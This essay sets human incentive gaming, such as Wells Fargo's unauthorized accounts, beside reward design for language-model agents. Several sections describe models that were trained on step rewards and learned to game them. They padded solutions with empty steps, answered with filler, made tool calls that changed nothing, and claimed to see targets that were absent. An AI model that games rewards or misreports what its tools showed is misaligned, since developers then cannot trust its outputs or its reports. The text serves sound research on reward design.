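Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, wanted each household to hold as many of its products as possible. A checking account, a savings account, a debit card and online banking each counted as a product. The bank aimed for eight per household and regularly published the average, which was just over six in the years before the scandal. It set sales goals for branches and their staff, and managers pressed employees hard to meet them.

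Thousands of Wells Fargo employees met their sales targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, described the methods in a September 2016 order. Staff opened a deposit account in a customer's name, moved some of the customer's money into it so that it looked active, and later moved the money back. They also applied for credit cards using customers' details, issued debit cards without permission, and made up email addresses to enrol customers in online banking.

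There are two main estimates of the number of accounts, both from analyses carried out for the bank.

| | First estimate (2016) | Second estimate (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts opened | May 2011 to mid-2015 | January 2009 to September 2016 |
| Accounts reviewed | 93.5 million | 165 million |
| Possibly unauthorized | 2.1 million | 3.5 million |
| Share of those reviewed | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The second estimate is higher because it covers more years, not because the analysts found a higher rate of abuse. Both estimates are based on how customers used the accounts, so they may include accounts that customers wanted but never used, and would miss accounts that customers accepted under pressure and then used.

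According to the regulator's order, about 85,000 of the 1.5 million suspect deposit accounts (fewer than 6 per cent) incurred fees, which came to about $2 million. Most customers therefore had no charge on their statements to alert them, so an unwanted account was much less likely than a badly fitted windshield to be traced to the person responsible.

### Why the bank's checks failed

Wells Fargo fired 5,300 employees over five years for reasons related to sales practices, but its board says it did not know this until regulators announced their penalties, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. The firings did little good while the sales goals stayed the same, because the replacements had the same reason to cheat.

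Wells Fargo's independent directors published the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* in April 2017, after their lawyers had interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors blamed a high-pressure sales culture and Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*, they found that Tolstedt "did not like to be challenged or hear negative information" and withheld the number of dismissals from the board. The bank's central risk, legal and personnel departments habitually deferred to division heads. These departments treated each case as one employee's misconduct and did not ask why there were so many.

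The bank also set a very high threshold for investigating employees. In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, brought charges against several former executives. According to the charges, the bank's monitoring flagged only employees whose suspicious activity put them in the top 0.01 per cent, and later the top 0.05 per cent. Among 100,000 employees, that would be 10 people, then 50. A clerk who opened a few unwanted accounts a month had almost no chance of being among them. The 10 per cent checking rate in the Shenzhen experiment was stricter, and it still let errors rise slightly.

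The directors had an interest in blaming executives. Four of them oversaw the investigation, including the chairman, Stephen Sanger, who had been a director since 2003. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objects that the report largely ignores the board's own failings. The public record partly supports this. In 2013, the Los Angeles Times reported on the pressure in the branches and on accounts opened without permission. The directors could have asked about dismissals then, whether or not Tolstedt wanted to tell them.

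### Penalties and a new pay plan

The first settlements, in September 2016, cost the bank $185 million in penalties, including $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In February 2020, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle investigations by the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It admitted that between 2002 and 2016 it had pressed employees to meet unrealistic sales goals, and that this led thousands of them to provide millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without consent. Prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal case if the bank complied with the terms for three years.

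Wells Fargo (2017) announced that the board was taking back a further $28 million from John Stumpf, the former chief executive, and $47 million from Tolstedt, bringing the total cost to executives to more than $180 million. In 2020, the Comptroller's office banned Stumpf from banking for life. Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation.

The longest-lasting restriction on the bank itself was a limit on its size. In February 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017 until it improved its risk management. The Comptroller's office ended its own order on sales practices in February 2024, and the Federal Reserve removed the limit in June 2025.

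Wells Fargo abolished product sales goals for its branches in October 2016. Its new pay plan raised the fixed share of pay and based the rest mainly on the whole branch's results. The plan also considered customer service and whether customers used their accounts, so employees gained nothing by opening accounts that stayed empty. The bank also began emailing customers soon after anyone opened a deposit account in their name. These emails would have exposed many of the earlier unauthorized accounts, at least where the bank had a genuine email address.

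In October 2016, the first month without the goals, the bank opened 44 per cent fewer consumer checking accounts than a year earlier. Presumably nobody had wanted some of the missing accounts. But the scandal was in the news every day and must have put off real customers too, so the fall does not measure how many accounts the goals had produced.

### How pressure builds just below a quota

Under a quota, the value of one more sale depends on how many the salesperson still needs and how much time is left. Suppose a bank pays $500 to anyone who sells 20 products in a month, and each customer has a 30 per cent chance of buying one. An invented sale is worth $500 times the amount it raises the chance of reaching 20.

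| Sales still needed | Five customers left | One customer left | No customers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $84 | $350 | $500 |
| 2 | $180 | $150 | $0 |
| 3 | $154 | $0 | $0 |
| 4 | $66 | $0 | $0 |

With a commission that paid the same $500 for 20 sales, an invented sale would be worth $25 in every row. Under the quota, someone who needs one more sale and has five customers left will probably make it honestly, so inventing a sale adds only $84 on average. If they are still one short at closing time, it adds $500. The zeros in the last column are for a single invented sale, and someone who is two short can still earn the $500 by inventing two.

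Salespeople who have reached the quota may stop there, as the operators in Roy's machine shop did at their informal ceiling. Those far below the quota may give up, unless they could lose their jobs for missing it. That was a risk at Sears and Wells Fargo, so even employees with little hope of a bonus were under pressure to sell.

In *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (1998), Paul Oyer studied whether bonuses affect the timing of sales in American manufacturing. Firms generally calculate sales bonuses by financial year, which ends in different months at different firms, so Oyer could separate the effect of a bonus deadline from that of Christmas or the weather. Sales rose at the end of a firm's financial year and fell at the start of the next, which suggests that salespeople hurried some orders and held back others. Prices tended to be lower at the end of the financial year,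 so part of the rise probably came from discounts.

Ian Larkin measured the cost of such discounts at a large software company in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014). The company paid a higher commission rate as a salesperson's quarterly sales grew. Salespeople therefore had reason to close a deal before the quarter ended if they were having a good quarter, and to delay it until the following quarter if they weren't. Larkin found that they granted much larger discounts when a deal's timing suited their own commission. The resulting mispricing cost the company 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue.

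A salesperson can earn more by offering a discount to close a sale while the commission rate is high. Suppose a customer will pay $1 million for software next quarter, when the salesperson's commission will be 5 per cent, or $50,000. To close the sale this quarter, when the rate is 10 per cent, the salesperson offers a $100,000 discount and earns $90,000 on the $900,000 price. The salesperson gains $40,000, and the company collects $100,000 less and pays $40,000 more in commission for the same sale.

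Staff who are short of a quota can also pad real orders. Workforce, a magazine about personnel management, describes a company that judged its salespeople by the average value of their orders. Those below the quota added items customers had not requested, and did so often enough that employees had a name for it, "silent sales". Customers usually noticed and returned the items, and the company paid to restock them.

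Supervisors can't be relied on to prevent this, because they often have quotas too. In *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, Benson (2013) studied 244 firms that used the same software to calculate sales pay. A sales manager who is close to their own quota has a reason to keep a weak salesperson and lower that person's target, even if the firm would do better with somebody else. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13 to 15 per cent of the cases in which managers kept poor performers or adjusted their quotas.

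In a training reward, a quota might be a bonus for any rollout with at least three searches. Salespeople hurry or delay deals to meet quotas, but the model can't shift searches between rollouts this way because the algorithm scores each rollout separately. The model also doesn't need a customer's agreement, so it can reach three with needless searches. A fourth search earns nothing, however, so a small quota limits the waste to three needless searches per rollout, while a bonus for every search has no such limit. The quota may therefore be safer than the per-search bonus for an agent, although among salespeople it causes distortions that a steady commission avoids.

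### Paying doctors by the service or by the patient

Doctors, like mechanics, both diagnose problems and fix them. Health systems have paid them through fee-for-service, a piece rate for each consultation, test or treatment, and through capitation, a flat sum per patient regardless of what the doctor does. *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour* (2011), by Heike Hennig-Schmidt, Reinhard Selten and Daniel Wiesen, compared the two in a laboratory, where the researchers could define exactly how much treatment each patient needed.

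Medical students in Germany played the role of doctors and chose how many services, from zero to ten, to provide to each of a series of imaginary patients. They could see how each choice affected their own earnings and the patient's health. The experimenters converted the health benefits into money for a charity that pays for eye operations, so neglecting an imaginary patient left less money to treat real ones.

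Students paid per service provided more than the patients needed, and those paid per patient provided less. Paying per patient reduced the number of services by about a third. A student who cared only about money would have provided none under that system, because each service had a cost and brought in nothing, yet most patients still got a fair amount of treatment. Concern for patients restrained the students under both systems. Similarly, the students in Wisconsin kept doing sums that barely paid.

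A doctor gains the fee minus the cost of providing each extra service, just as an agent gains the bonus minus the penalty (b − c) for each useless call. If the fee equals the cost, the number of services does not affect the doctor's income, and the doctor can decide based on the patient's interest. Similarly, if an agent's bonus equals the penalty, only the outcome reward influences whether it makes a call, and that reward gives little guidance to a model that has not yet learned to use its tools.

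Among the students' patients, those who needed little treatment were better off when the doctor received a flat payment, and those who needed a lot were better off under fee-for-service.

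## Rewards added up over steps: circling bicycles and padded solutions

Rewards that add up over many steps have the same weakness as fee-for-service pay, because an agent can keep collecting them without finishing the task. Researchers saw this problem long before language models, when a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles.

### The cyclist

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that the bicycle circled its starting point, though later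 accounts, such as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), say it circled the goal.

A soccer-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball is an even closer parallel to a per-action bonus. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate.

Adding rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s (such as a position of the bicycle) a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives a bonus of

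γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues proved that this bonus leaves the best policy, or rule for choosing an action in each state, unchanged. Without knowing more about the task, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of bonus will do the same.

A loop shows why. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the result, gives an example in which each move loses the agent 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose A, B and C are three positions on the way to the goal, with potentials of 0, 3 and 6, and γ = 1. The agent rides from A to C and back.

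| Move | Fixed bonus for moving forward | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +3 | 3 − 0 = +3 |
| B to C | +3 | 6 − 3 = +3 |
| C to B | 0 | 3 − 6 = −3 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Whole loop | +6 | 0 |

After subtracting the penalty for four moves, the loop earns 2 points with the fixed bonus and loses 4 with the potential-based one. With the fixed bonus, the agent can always gain 2 more points by riding another loop before heading for the goal, so the best policy never reaches it. With the potential-based bonus, the potentials in the middle of any path cancel, so the total bonus is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, which is the same for every route between the same two places.

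### Why a bonus per search fails the same test

A search agent never returns to exactly the same state, because its record of the task grows with every call. But a fixed bonus per search still doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because ordinary per-action bonuses include no deduction when the task ends. Let the potential Φ be b times the number of searches so far. Each search raises Φ by b, so the agent earns the usual bonus. With γ = 1, the theorem also requires Φ to be zero once the task is over. Giving an answer after n searches lowers Φ from n × b to zero, so the agent loses all the bonuses it earned. With b = 0.05, a rollout with ten searches would earn 0.50 on the way and lose 0.50 at the end.

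Adding the offsetting deduction doesn't help developers who score only whole rollouts, because it gives every rollout on the same question the same total bonus. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning only if the algorithm uses the rewards from individual steps.

Even then, the theorem is about the best policy and does not guarantee that an agent will learn it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid divided by a wall or a line of lava with a single opening. One bonus rewarded the agents for reducing their straight-line distance to the goal and, like Randløv and Alstrøm's, did not penalize them for moving away. The agents did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs with this bonus, and nearly all their test attempts ended in loops. Stepping back and forth between two squares yielded about 2.0 in discounted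 reward, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

The potential-based version of the same bonus mostly stopped the circling. In the final tests, these agents reached the goal in 97 per cent of attempts on the wall task and 61 per cent on the lava task, but agents with no bonus reached it in 100 and 76 per cent. The straight line to the goal often led into an obstacle, and a potential based on the shortest open route raised success on the lava task to 93 per cent.

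The straight-line potential also raised the share of early training attempts that ended in lava from 23 per cent without a bonus to 53 per cent. The potential was negative until an attempt ended, when it became zero, so dying earned the agent a bonus for the whole increase at once. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned 0.12. Over a whole attempt, the bonuses add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the best policy still avoids lava, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this.

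### Language models that padded their solutions

Developers also give language models rewards for individual steps. In mathematics they often use a process reward model, a second model that estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added the process reward model's scores to a reward for the right answer. The model they were training learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, some just a single word or an emoji.

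In one solution, sensible but empty steps such as "Understand pattern" scored above 0.9, and meaningless ones still scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The step scores added up to 146, while a right answer was worth 5. Since no step scored below zero, the model could always gain by adding another.

Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with nonsense or repetition and found that the usual remedies for long answers did not reliably help. A fixed penalty per step still left many padded versions with higher scores than the originals, which happens whenever a useless step scores more than the penalty. Dividing the reward by the solution's length failed when they repeated the last sentence often enough.

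They proposed two other remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.13 gets −0.77. The model therefore can't raise its total reward by adding more good steps, though bad steps still lower it.

Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing because the reward for the right answer already covers it. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.6, they get 0.1, −0.15, 0.95 and 0. These rewards add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, and adding twenty more steps in the middle would not change the total. The scores cancel much as they do in Ng and colleagues' formula.

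| Reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy on a mathematics test |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and raw step scores | 11.2% |
| Right answers and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers and step scores with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2 per cent figure comes from the first of five passes through the training questions, because performance deteriorated in later passes. Clip and Delta prevented this decline, but adding step scores then improved on rewarding right answers alone by less than one percentage point. Most larger models also gained a little from the combination.

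### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the padding on adding up step scores, and use the lowest score instead. If four steps score 0.6, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3, the sum is 1.0 and the minimum is −0.4. Another step worth 0.5 raises the sum to 1.5 but does not change the minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, since those steps led to it, and later steps get zero. In practice, the method uses a weighted sum that gives almost all the weight to the lowest score.

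With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. The model learned to write introductions describing its approach, which scored well, and to avoid the calculations, where it could make mistakes. By step 80 its average on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps and the best version averaged 49.3. Training with the minimum also took only about 30 per cent as many steps to match the accuracy of a model trained only on checked answers.

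Basing the reward on the weakest step creates an incentive to take fewer steps. If a firm paid tree planters according to their worst tree of the day, the safest choice would be to plant one tree well and stop. Around training step 270, the model similarly began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it judged each step without access to later steps.

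Cheng and colleagues prevented this by also rewarding right answers on a tenth of the problems. The average rose to 53.3, though nearly all of the improvement came from one set of 40 competition problems. On the other four tests, the models trained on step scores, on checked answers and on the mixture all averaged between 45 and 46. The main argument for the mixture is therefore that training stayed stable.

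Even checking the answers did not always prevent padding. In another run, with the step scores doubled, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked as correct. Training collapsed within five steps. When Cheng and colleagues withheld the reward from solutions that a program identified as repetitive, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

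Padding has since appeared in other tasks. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a critique-writing model repeated the same critiques to collect more process reward, while its outcome reward fell. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) reports that a reward for longer reasoning led a model to fill its answers with blank lines and identical steps.

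*Cliff* (2026) works out when padding gives no advantage under a reward based on a solution's first mistake. In effect, each word before the mistake earns a fraction λ of what a word in a correct solution earns, minus a baseline b. Correct solutions in the experiments were about 0.3 times the maximum length, so keeping λ below 0.3 ensures that a long wrong solution can't earn more than a correct one. Ensuring that a wrong solution gains nothing by delaying its mistake requires a much smaller λ, at most 0.05 if a word in a correct solution earns 1 and b is 0.05. The main experiments set λ to zero, which may be stricter than necessary because extra words before a mistake can also be real progress.

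### How GRPO magnifies a small bonus

Making the bonus very small often fails to prevent these problems under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that scores each rollout against others on the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

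Suppose four rollouts all give the right answer, worth 1, and make one, two, three and four calls. With a bonus of 0.01 per call, their rewards are 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.04. The average is 1.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0112, so the normalized scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With a bonus of 1 per call, the differences from the average and the standard deviation are both a hundred times as large, so the normalized scores are the same. Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which gives ±1.16 and ±0.39, but the size of the bonus still cancels out.

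The bonus does not cancel when some answers are right and others wrong.

| Rollout in a mixed group | Normalized score, bonus 0.01 | Normalized score, bonus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, one call | 0.97 | −0.63 |
| Right, four calls | 1.03 | 1.26 |
| Wrong, one call | −1.03 | −1.26 |
| Wrong, four calls | −0.97 | 0.63 |

With the small bonus, right answers still score well above wrong ones, and three extra calls add only 0.06 to the score. In the group where every answer was right, the same three calls added 2.68, about 45 times as much. With the large bonus, a wrong answer with four calls scores higher than a right answer with one. Keeping the bonus below the break-even level described earlier therefore keeps right answers ahead of wrong ones in mixed groups, but does nothing to reduce the incentive to make extra calls when all the answers are right. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*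 (2026) derives the same pattern for added rewards in general.

So a small bonus encourages extra calls most strongly on questions that the model already answers reliably, where it probably needs them least. The number of such questions grows as training succeeds. An unconditional bonus has the same effect on questions that the model always gets wrong. But even a large bonus has no effect if every rollout makes the same number of calls. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related failure, in which normalization removed a bonus that multiplied every correct rollout's reward by the same factor.

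Some versions of the method, such as Dr. GRPO, skip the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares Dr. GRPO with GRPO. Without the division, the four correct rollouts score between −0.015 and 0.015 with the small bonus and between −1.5 and 1.5 with the large one, so the size of the bonus matters again.

Skipping the division seems to do little harm. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO solved 53 and 54 per cent of school mathematics problems in two runs, compared with 53 per cent under the standard method. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that skipping the division improved results when the reward was noisy and made little difference when it was reliable. *RAGEN-2* (2026) explains that when rewards in a group barely differ,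 the division magnifies random noise. These comparisons did not involve a bonus per call, so they don't show how much padding the change would prevent.

### An editing agent that kept looking

Another way to control the pressure is to normalize the outcome reward and the step scores separately, then multiply the step scores by a weight. The weight then keeps its effect even if every answer is right. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) did this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* with an agent that edits film trailers. The agent used tools to look at frames, listen to audio and check its work. Another model scored each turn, and those scores had a weight of 0.5.

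| Reward | Tool calls per rollout | Rollouts cut off at a limit | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.4 | 1.5% | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 52.2 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| Outcome and step scores, fixed weight | 165.8 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| Outcome and step scores, weight reduced to zero | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

With the fixed weight, the agent made three times as many calls as with the outcome reward alone, and often ran out of time before delivering anything. Its step scores kept rising while the quality of its work fell. Zhao and colleagues compared each turn only with turns at the same point in other rollouts and did not add up the scores, so the agent earned nothing directly for taking more turns. The more likely cause is that the judge gave higher scores for another careful look at the footage than for finishing the job. An agent can still overuse an action when step scores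 are not added up, if the scorer rates that action above the alternatives every time.

The best results came from phasing out the step scores during training. Zhao and colleagues kept the scores' weight at 0.5 for the first 20 of 50 updates, reduced it to zero over the next ten and then used only the outcome reward. Most of the gain over using the outcome reward alone came from the longest tasks, which involved sound and transitions. The score on those tasks rose from 0.201 to 0.293. On the three shorter kinds of task, the two methods averaged almost the same, at 0.568 and 0.559. Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and a developer with a new task would not have that run as a guide.

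### Paying only for improvement

A developer who knows what a good action looks like can reward progress instead of activity. In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code that rotates, flips and crops images. For training questions that needed a crop, they knew which part of the image mattered. They scored each crop by how well it matched that region, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and rewarded only improvement over the best crop so far.

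Suppose the model makes four crops with overlaps of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. It earns 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, a total of 0.6. If it earned the full overlap each time, the total would be 1.8 and would keep growing with every crop. Like Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist, the model isn't penalized for moving backwards, but it earns nothing for regaining overlap it has already reached, so it can't increase its reward by alternating between worse and better crops. Investment funds use a similar rule when they charge a performance fee only on gains above the fund's previous peak.

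This limits the total reward but not the number of attempts. Guo and colleagues found that the model kept cropping for tiny improvements after it had enough information to answer. An improvement from 0.80 to 0.82 earned little, but the extra call carried no penalty. The model also tried rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn, because one of them would earn the reward for the correct rotation. In one case it turned the image the right way up, kept rotating and got the answer wrong.

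They added three penalties to stop this, each of which took 0.5 from the reward:

- using more than one tool-call turn beyond the number of tools required
- reaching the right answer after a crop that almost entirely missed the relevant region
- rotating or flipping an image that needed no tools.

On a test that requires several tools, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 60.1 with the full reward, 55.9 without the penalties and 50.7 without the bonuses for tool use. On a test of finding small details, it scored 83.7, 71.2 and 78.5, respectively. On this second test, the model trained with bonuses but no penalties scored lower than both the one trained with penalties but no bonuses and the original model, which scored 74.6.

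Before training began, Guo and colleagues also removed questions the model always got right or always got wrong. This leaves fewer groups in which GRPO would magnify a small bonus, although more may appear during training if the model learns to answer some of the remaining questions correctly every time.

The model received a further bonus for using tools that were not on the required list, provided its answer was right. Guo and colleagues present the rise in this tool use as evidence that the model was discovering helpful tools. But the model earned the bonus in any correct rollout, whether or not the extra tools helped, so some of those adjustments to contrast or brightness may have contributed nothing.

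Rewarding improvement works best when the developer can measure progress at every step. Guo and colleagues could compare each crop with a known region of the image. A web search rarely has such a target, because several pages may contain the answer and a search that seems fruitless may rule out a wrong answer.

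## DeepEyes: a zoom bonus paid only for correct answers

A developer who doesn't know which actions were useful can still look at the final answer and give the bonus only when that answer is correct. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, May 2025) did this with a model that answers questions about pictures and can zoom into them. It was developed at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, and Xi'an Jiaotong University. The model learned to zoom on most questions and its scores rose, but later tests showed that it mostly ignored the enlarged images.

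### A model that was reluctant to zoom

DeepEyes started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open language model that also takes images as input. Given a picture and a question, it writes its reasoning and then either answers or gives the coordinates of a rectangle. If it gives coordinates, software crops the picture to that rectangle and returns the enlarged crop, and the model continues. Zooming in should help with details such as the colour of a distant cart, which may cover only a few pixels of a large photograph.

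In early attempts the model rarely zoomed, and when it did, it often chose the wrong part of the picture. Developers commonly address this with a warm-up in which the model first learns to imitate worked examples. Zheng and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting such examples, so they used a bonus and carefully selected the training questions.

Of the 47,000 questions, about 47 per cent concerned small details in photographs, 30 per cent scientific charts, and 23 per cent mathematics or other reasoning. Zheng and colleagues removed questions that the original model always or never got right. They also kept a photograph question only if the model could answer it when given the correct region. This test showed that the region was enough to answer the question, but not that the model needed it. They did not apply the test to the chart and reasoning questions.

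### What the bonus rewards

The reward for each rollout is

score = accuracy + format + bonus,

where the format term penalizes badly structured output. The model gets the bonus once, if its answer is correct and it zoomed at least once, so a useless first zoom still earns the full bonus whenever the answer is right.

The bonus can even reward zooms that do harm. Let p be the chance of a right answer without zooming, q the chance with zooming, and b the bonus. If a right answer is worth 1, answering directly earns p on average and zooming earns q × (1 + b), leaving out the format term. Zooming therefore scores higher whenever

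q > p / (1 + b).

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* describes a version of the scheme in which the bonus, b, is 1. With that bonus, zooming would score higher even if it lowered accuracy from 80 to 41 per cent.

The expected bonus is also largest on the questions the model already gets right most often, where it is least useful. A zoom that doesn't affect the answer earns p × b on average, which is 0.05b on a question the model gets right 5% of the time and 0.95b on one it gets right 95% of the time. GRPO, which Zheng and colleagues used, adds to this effect by magnifying even a small bonus when every rollout on a question is correct.

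### Training with and without the bonus

Zheng and colleagues compared three versions of the reward on V-Star, a test of small details in photographs, and on two tests with very large images, HR-Bench 4K and 8K. They also trained a model on the same questions without a zoom tool.

| Training | Zooming during training | V-Star | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
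| Zoom tool, no bonus | Fell quickly, then stopped | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Zoom tool, bonus for any zoom | Stayed at a basic level | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Zoom tool, bonus only if correct | Increased | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| No zoom tool | – | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |

Comparing DeepEyes with the version trained without a bonus probably overstates the bonus's value. That version scored well below the original model on the two tests with large images. It scored 53.4 on HR-Bench 4K, while the model trained without a tool, which couldn't zoom either, scored 75.4. Something other than the lack of zooming must have gone wrong in the run without a bonus.

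Training with the conditional bonus gave slightly higher scores than training with the unconditional one on all three tests. The difference was five of the 191 questions on V-Star and less than a point on HR-Bench 8K. Filtering the training questions made a larger difference on the two HR-Bench tests, which use large images. When Zheng and colleagues trained only on photograph questions, filtering them raised the score from 68.9 to 74.1 on HR-Bench 4K and from 67.3 to 71.0 on HR-Bench 8K.

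### Three stages of tool use

Zheng and colleagues describe three stages in the 80 steps of training with the conditional bonus. During the first 20 steps, the model zoomed more and more, but its crops seldom matched the relevant part of the picture. From step 20 to 45, it zoomed very often, and its answers and crops both became more accurate. After that, it zoomed less and wrote shorter answers, while the accuracy of its answers and crops stayed high.

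They interpret the last stage as the model learning to zoom only when necessary. But the bonus could explain much of the decline, since a rollout needs only one zoom to earn it. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* that nearly all of the finished model's V-Star rollouts they analysed contained a single zoom. The bonus would produce this pattern whether or not the model needed to zoom.

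### Replacing the crop

In November 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether DeepEyes and two similar models, PixelReasoner and CodeV, used what they saw (*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, 2026). Like DeepEyes, PixelReasoner zooms by giving coordinates. CodeV works with images by writing code, and its developers had rewarded it for cropping the correct region.

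Zhao and colleagues first compared each model's accuracy with and without its tools.

| Model | V-Star, with / without | HR-Bench 4K, with / without | HR-Bench 8K, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 81.8 / 83.8 | 74.5 / 73.9 | 70.9 / 69.5 |
| PixelReasoner | 82.5 / 79.9 | 72.9 / 74.6 | 65.4 / 66.5 |
| CodeV | 80.6 / 77.7 | 75.0 / 72.8 | 69.4 / 68.2 |

Zooming added at most 3 points and sometimes lowered the score. According to the paper's summary, all three models used their tools on more than 94 per cent of questions. The detailed results support this for DeepEyes, which zoomed on practically every question, and for CodeV, but not for PixelReasoner, which used its tool on 76 per cent of V-Star questions and only 41 per cent of HR-Bench 8K questions.

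DeepEyes originally scored 11.8 points more on HR-Bench 8K than the model trained without a zoom tool, but most of that lead did not depend on zooming during the test. With its tool removed, DeepEyes still scored 69.5.

Zhao and colleagues then let each model choose its first crop on V-Star, but replaced the image that the tool returned. Some replacements showed the target, such as the cart in a question about the cart's colour. Others showed a random part of the picture that didn't contain the target. Another model judged whether the next piece of reasoning claimed that the target was visible.

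| Model | Claimed to see an absent target | Denied seeing a visible target | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% | 50.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% | 55.2% |

DeepEyes did no better than chance because it almost always reported the target as visible, including for 98 per cent of completely black images. It made the same false report in 94 per cent of cases where its own crop had missed the target, so replacing the crop did not create the problem. Human annotators agreed with the judging model on 95.6 per cent of the replaced images they checked.

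One likely reason is that DeepEyes stated or clearly implied an answer before its first zoom on 88 per cent of questions, and it kept that answer 95 per cent of the time. When asked about the cart, for instance, it wrote that the cart was green, chose the option "green" and only then zoomed in. These zooms were decorative tool calls, meaning that their results had no influence on the answer, and they earned the bonus whenever the first answer was right. PixelReasoner answered this early on only 22 per cent of questions and CodeV on 8 per cent, so their errors must have other causes.

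Wang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about DeepEyes in August 2026 using a different method. They replaced every crop in a rollout with one from elsewhere in the picture, and accuracy on V-Star went from 83.3 to 83.8 per cent. On four other tests it changed by no more than 1.6 points. The same replacement cut the V-Star accuracy of another model, Mini-o3, from 87.8 to 23.6 per cent. Much of that fall came from Mini-o3 rejecting the replacement crops and zooming again until it ran out of turns, which still shows that it was looking at the crops.

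They also measured the probability the model gave to the right answer minus the probability it gave to the most likely wrong one, before and after a zoom. A real crop from DeepEyes' tool raised this difference by an average of 0.412, and an irrelevant crop raised it by 0.359. Only 0.053 of the increase, about an eighth, therefore came from what the crop showed, and the rest came with the act of zooming.

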